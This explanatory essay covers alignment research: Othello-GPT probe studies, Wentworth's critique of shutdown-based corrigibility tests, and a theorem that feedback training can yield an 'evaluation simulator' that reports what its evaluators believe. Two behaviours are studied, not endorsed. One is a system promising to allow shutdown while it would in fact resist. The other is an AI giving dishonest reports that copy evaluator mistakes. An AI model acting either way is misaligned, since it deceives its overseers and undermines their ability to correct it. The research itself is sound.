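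The board game Othello became the standard test case. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules, and it learned to suggest legal moves. Their probes could read from its internal states which squares held black or white discs. When the researchers changed those states so that the probes read a different board, the network's suggested moves changed to fit that board. This was much better evidence than the probe readings alone, for the same reason that switching on a mouse's place cells was better evidence than recording them.

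Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that simple linear probes worked much better when they were trained to detect "the current player's disc" and "the opponent's disc" instead of black and white. A probe's results therefore depend partly on how researchers describe the board. In 2024 another group concluded that the network had learned a bag of heuristics, many small rules that each work in some positions, rather than one general procedure for updating the board.

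Vafa and colleagues applied their own test to Othello in 2025. Their networks chose legal moves more than 99% of the time, but they did not reliably treat two sequences of moves alike when both led to the same board. They also tended to confuse different boards that allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained a network further to report the whole board, the board it reported often had some discs wrong but exactly the right legal moves. We should expect this if training rewards only predicting the next move, because two boards with the same legal moves are interchangeable for that purpose, even though their legal moves may differ later in the game.

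However, their results also include evidence that the networks represent the board. They trained networks to predict which colour had more discs, which depends on the whole position. A transformer that had first learned to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch. The first network had evidently learned a good deal about the board that was useful for the new task. Together, the Othello studies suggest that the networks represent the board well enough to choose moves, and that they can use some but not all of this information for other tasks.

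Even if intervening on a state changes the moves a network suggests, the state might stand for either a disc on a square or the set of moves that the disc makes legal. Researchers can distinguish the two by finding boards with different discs but the same legal moves, and checking whether the state differs. They can construct such cases at will in a toy world, but doing so is much harder for a language model's state for "electron", because nobody has a complete list of what else that state might be tracking.

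### Typing "shut down" is not shutting down

Researchers can also confuse symbols with referents when they interpret what a language model writes. *Symbol/Referent Confusions in Language Model Alignment Experiments* (Wentworth, 2023) discusses a simple test of whether a model is corrigible, meaning it lets people correct it or switch it off. A user types "I need to shut you down to adjust your goals" and asks whether that is all right. The model answers that it will not resist. Some people took this as evidence that the model is corrigible.

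Wentworth points out that nobody in this test tries to shut anything down, which the user would do by pressing a reset button or stopping the program on the server. The test contains a sentence about a shutdown and a sentence about not resisting, but it doesn't show how the system would respond to an actual shutdown.

One defence is that the model is playing a character in a story, and the character does allow the shutdown. Wentworth answers that even in the story, the user only claims to be about to shut the assistant down, and the assistant only claims that it won't resist. Anyone who concludes that these things happen is assuming the characters' claims are true. A narrator could partly fix this by describing what the user does and asking the model what the assistant does next.

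He also describes a better experiment, for a system that uses a language model to make plans and then carries them out by running code:

1. Give the system a goal, let it work for a while, and pause it.
2. Find the place where it records new observations, and write there that the user is trying to shut it down.
3. Let it continue, and see whether it plans to allow the shutdown and acts on that plan.

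The inserted sentence is false, since nobody is shutting the system down yet. But it now functions as an observation inside the system, and the plans lead to real actions. Wentworth thinks a good result would be clear evidence of some corrigibility in that particular system. It would not be evidence about systems built in other ways, or about problems that don't show in a system's behaviour.

Critics reply that words are evidence about conduct. A later reviewer of Wentworth's essay gives the example of a diary entry that reads "Met John. Chemist." A more exact entry would say that a man introduced himself as John and claimed to be a chemist, but people usually are who they say they are. The reviewer also asked two models to predict how an unnamed model had behaved in a published experiment. Claude 3 Opus correctly predicted that it would give more harmful answers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet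 predicted that it would not. This is the right kind of test because it compares a model's statements with a model's behavior, but one correct answer out of two doesn't show much.

The dispute depends on how often systems promise not to resist a shutdown when they would in fact resist it. Suppose systems that would resist make this promise 90% of the time, and systems that would allow a shutdown make it 99% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the promise then multiplies the odds that a system is corrigible by 0.99/0.90, or only 1.1. If resistant systems made the promise just 10% of the time, it would multiply the odds by about 10. Critics are therefore right that the promise is evidence, but nobody can say how strong it is without also observing how systems behave. Since developers train chatbots to give agreeable answers, the 90% figure may be closer to the truth.

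### Asking a network what it believes

A related problem is how to train an AI to report what it believes, including about variables that the people asking can't observe. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Friedl and colleagues define the problem precisely and prove that a common approach is not guaranteed to solve it.

Friedl and colleagues distinguish truthfulness from honesty. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it gives the value the AI considers most probable. After one flash, the observer of the sealed box gives the switch a 75% chance of being at A in the next second. The honest answer is then "A", even if the switch turns out to be at B. They prove that, in suitable environments, a capable enough AI with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful. Developers might therefore hope to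 train honesty by rewarding correct answers.

But developers can reward only the answers they judge correct. Suppose they train an AI to report the position of the switch, using boxes they can open. They later ask about sealed boxes, where they have to judge from the lamp but the AI also has a microphone. The table compares two AIs that this training could produce. One reports what it believes, and the other reports what the developers would believe.

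| | An opened box in training | A sealed box later |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the switch | A | B |
| What the evaluators believe | A | A |
| What the honest AI answers | A | B |
| What the other AI answers | A | A |

Friedl and colleagues call the second AI an evaluation simulator. The two AIs give the same answers during training, so feedback on those answers cannot favour the honest one. According to the theorem, such training may produce the evaluation simulator even if the evaluators never make a mistake. If they make mistakes that the AI can learn to predict, an AI that earns the highest reward will copy those mistakes, so it is certain to be dishonest.

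The impossibility result depends on several assumptions:

- The AI is "robustly capable", which means that it always acts in the best way for its goal, however circumstances change.
- The training procedure has no preference between AIs that do equally well in training.
- The evaluators make mistakes in some situation that did not occur in training.
- The AI and the developers use the same set of variables, and each question clearly refers to one of them.
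- The AI is never wrong about what it observes directly.

The theorem shows only that good behaviour in training can't rule out evaluation simulators, not that feedback usually produces them. The second assumption is the easiest to question. Real training procedures favour some networks over others that behave identically on the training data, as the effect of memory on the planet-predicting networks suggests. If honest networks were simpler to learn, training might usually produce them. But simulating the evaluators might be simpler in some cases, and nobody can tell from the answers alone which kind of network training has produced.

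Developers could also try to base the feedback on the AI's internal states. Friedl and colleagues suggest this for future work, and their theorem does not rule it out. Developers would need to find the AI's belief about the switch and distinguish it from the AI's belief about what the evaluators think. A capable AI may well represent both, and in training the two beliefs agree whenever the evaluators are right, so a probe fitted to those cases could identify the wrong one. To separate them, researchers would need cases where the evaluators are wrong and somebody else knows the answer, or an intervention that changes one belief without changing the other.

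Friedl and colleagues acknowledge a further difficulty that the assumption of shared variables leaves out. Suppose the AI has listened to the box and concluded that it contains a punched tape. The developers ask whether the switch is at A or B. The formal framework allows only those two answers, and neither matches what the AI believes. An honest AI would need to be able to answer that there is no switch, and the developers would need some way to tell this answer from a mistake.
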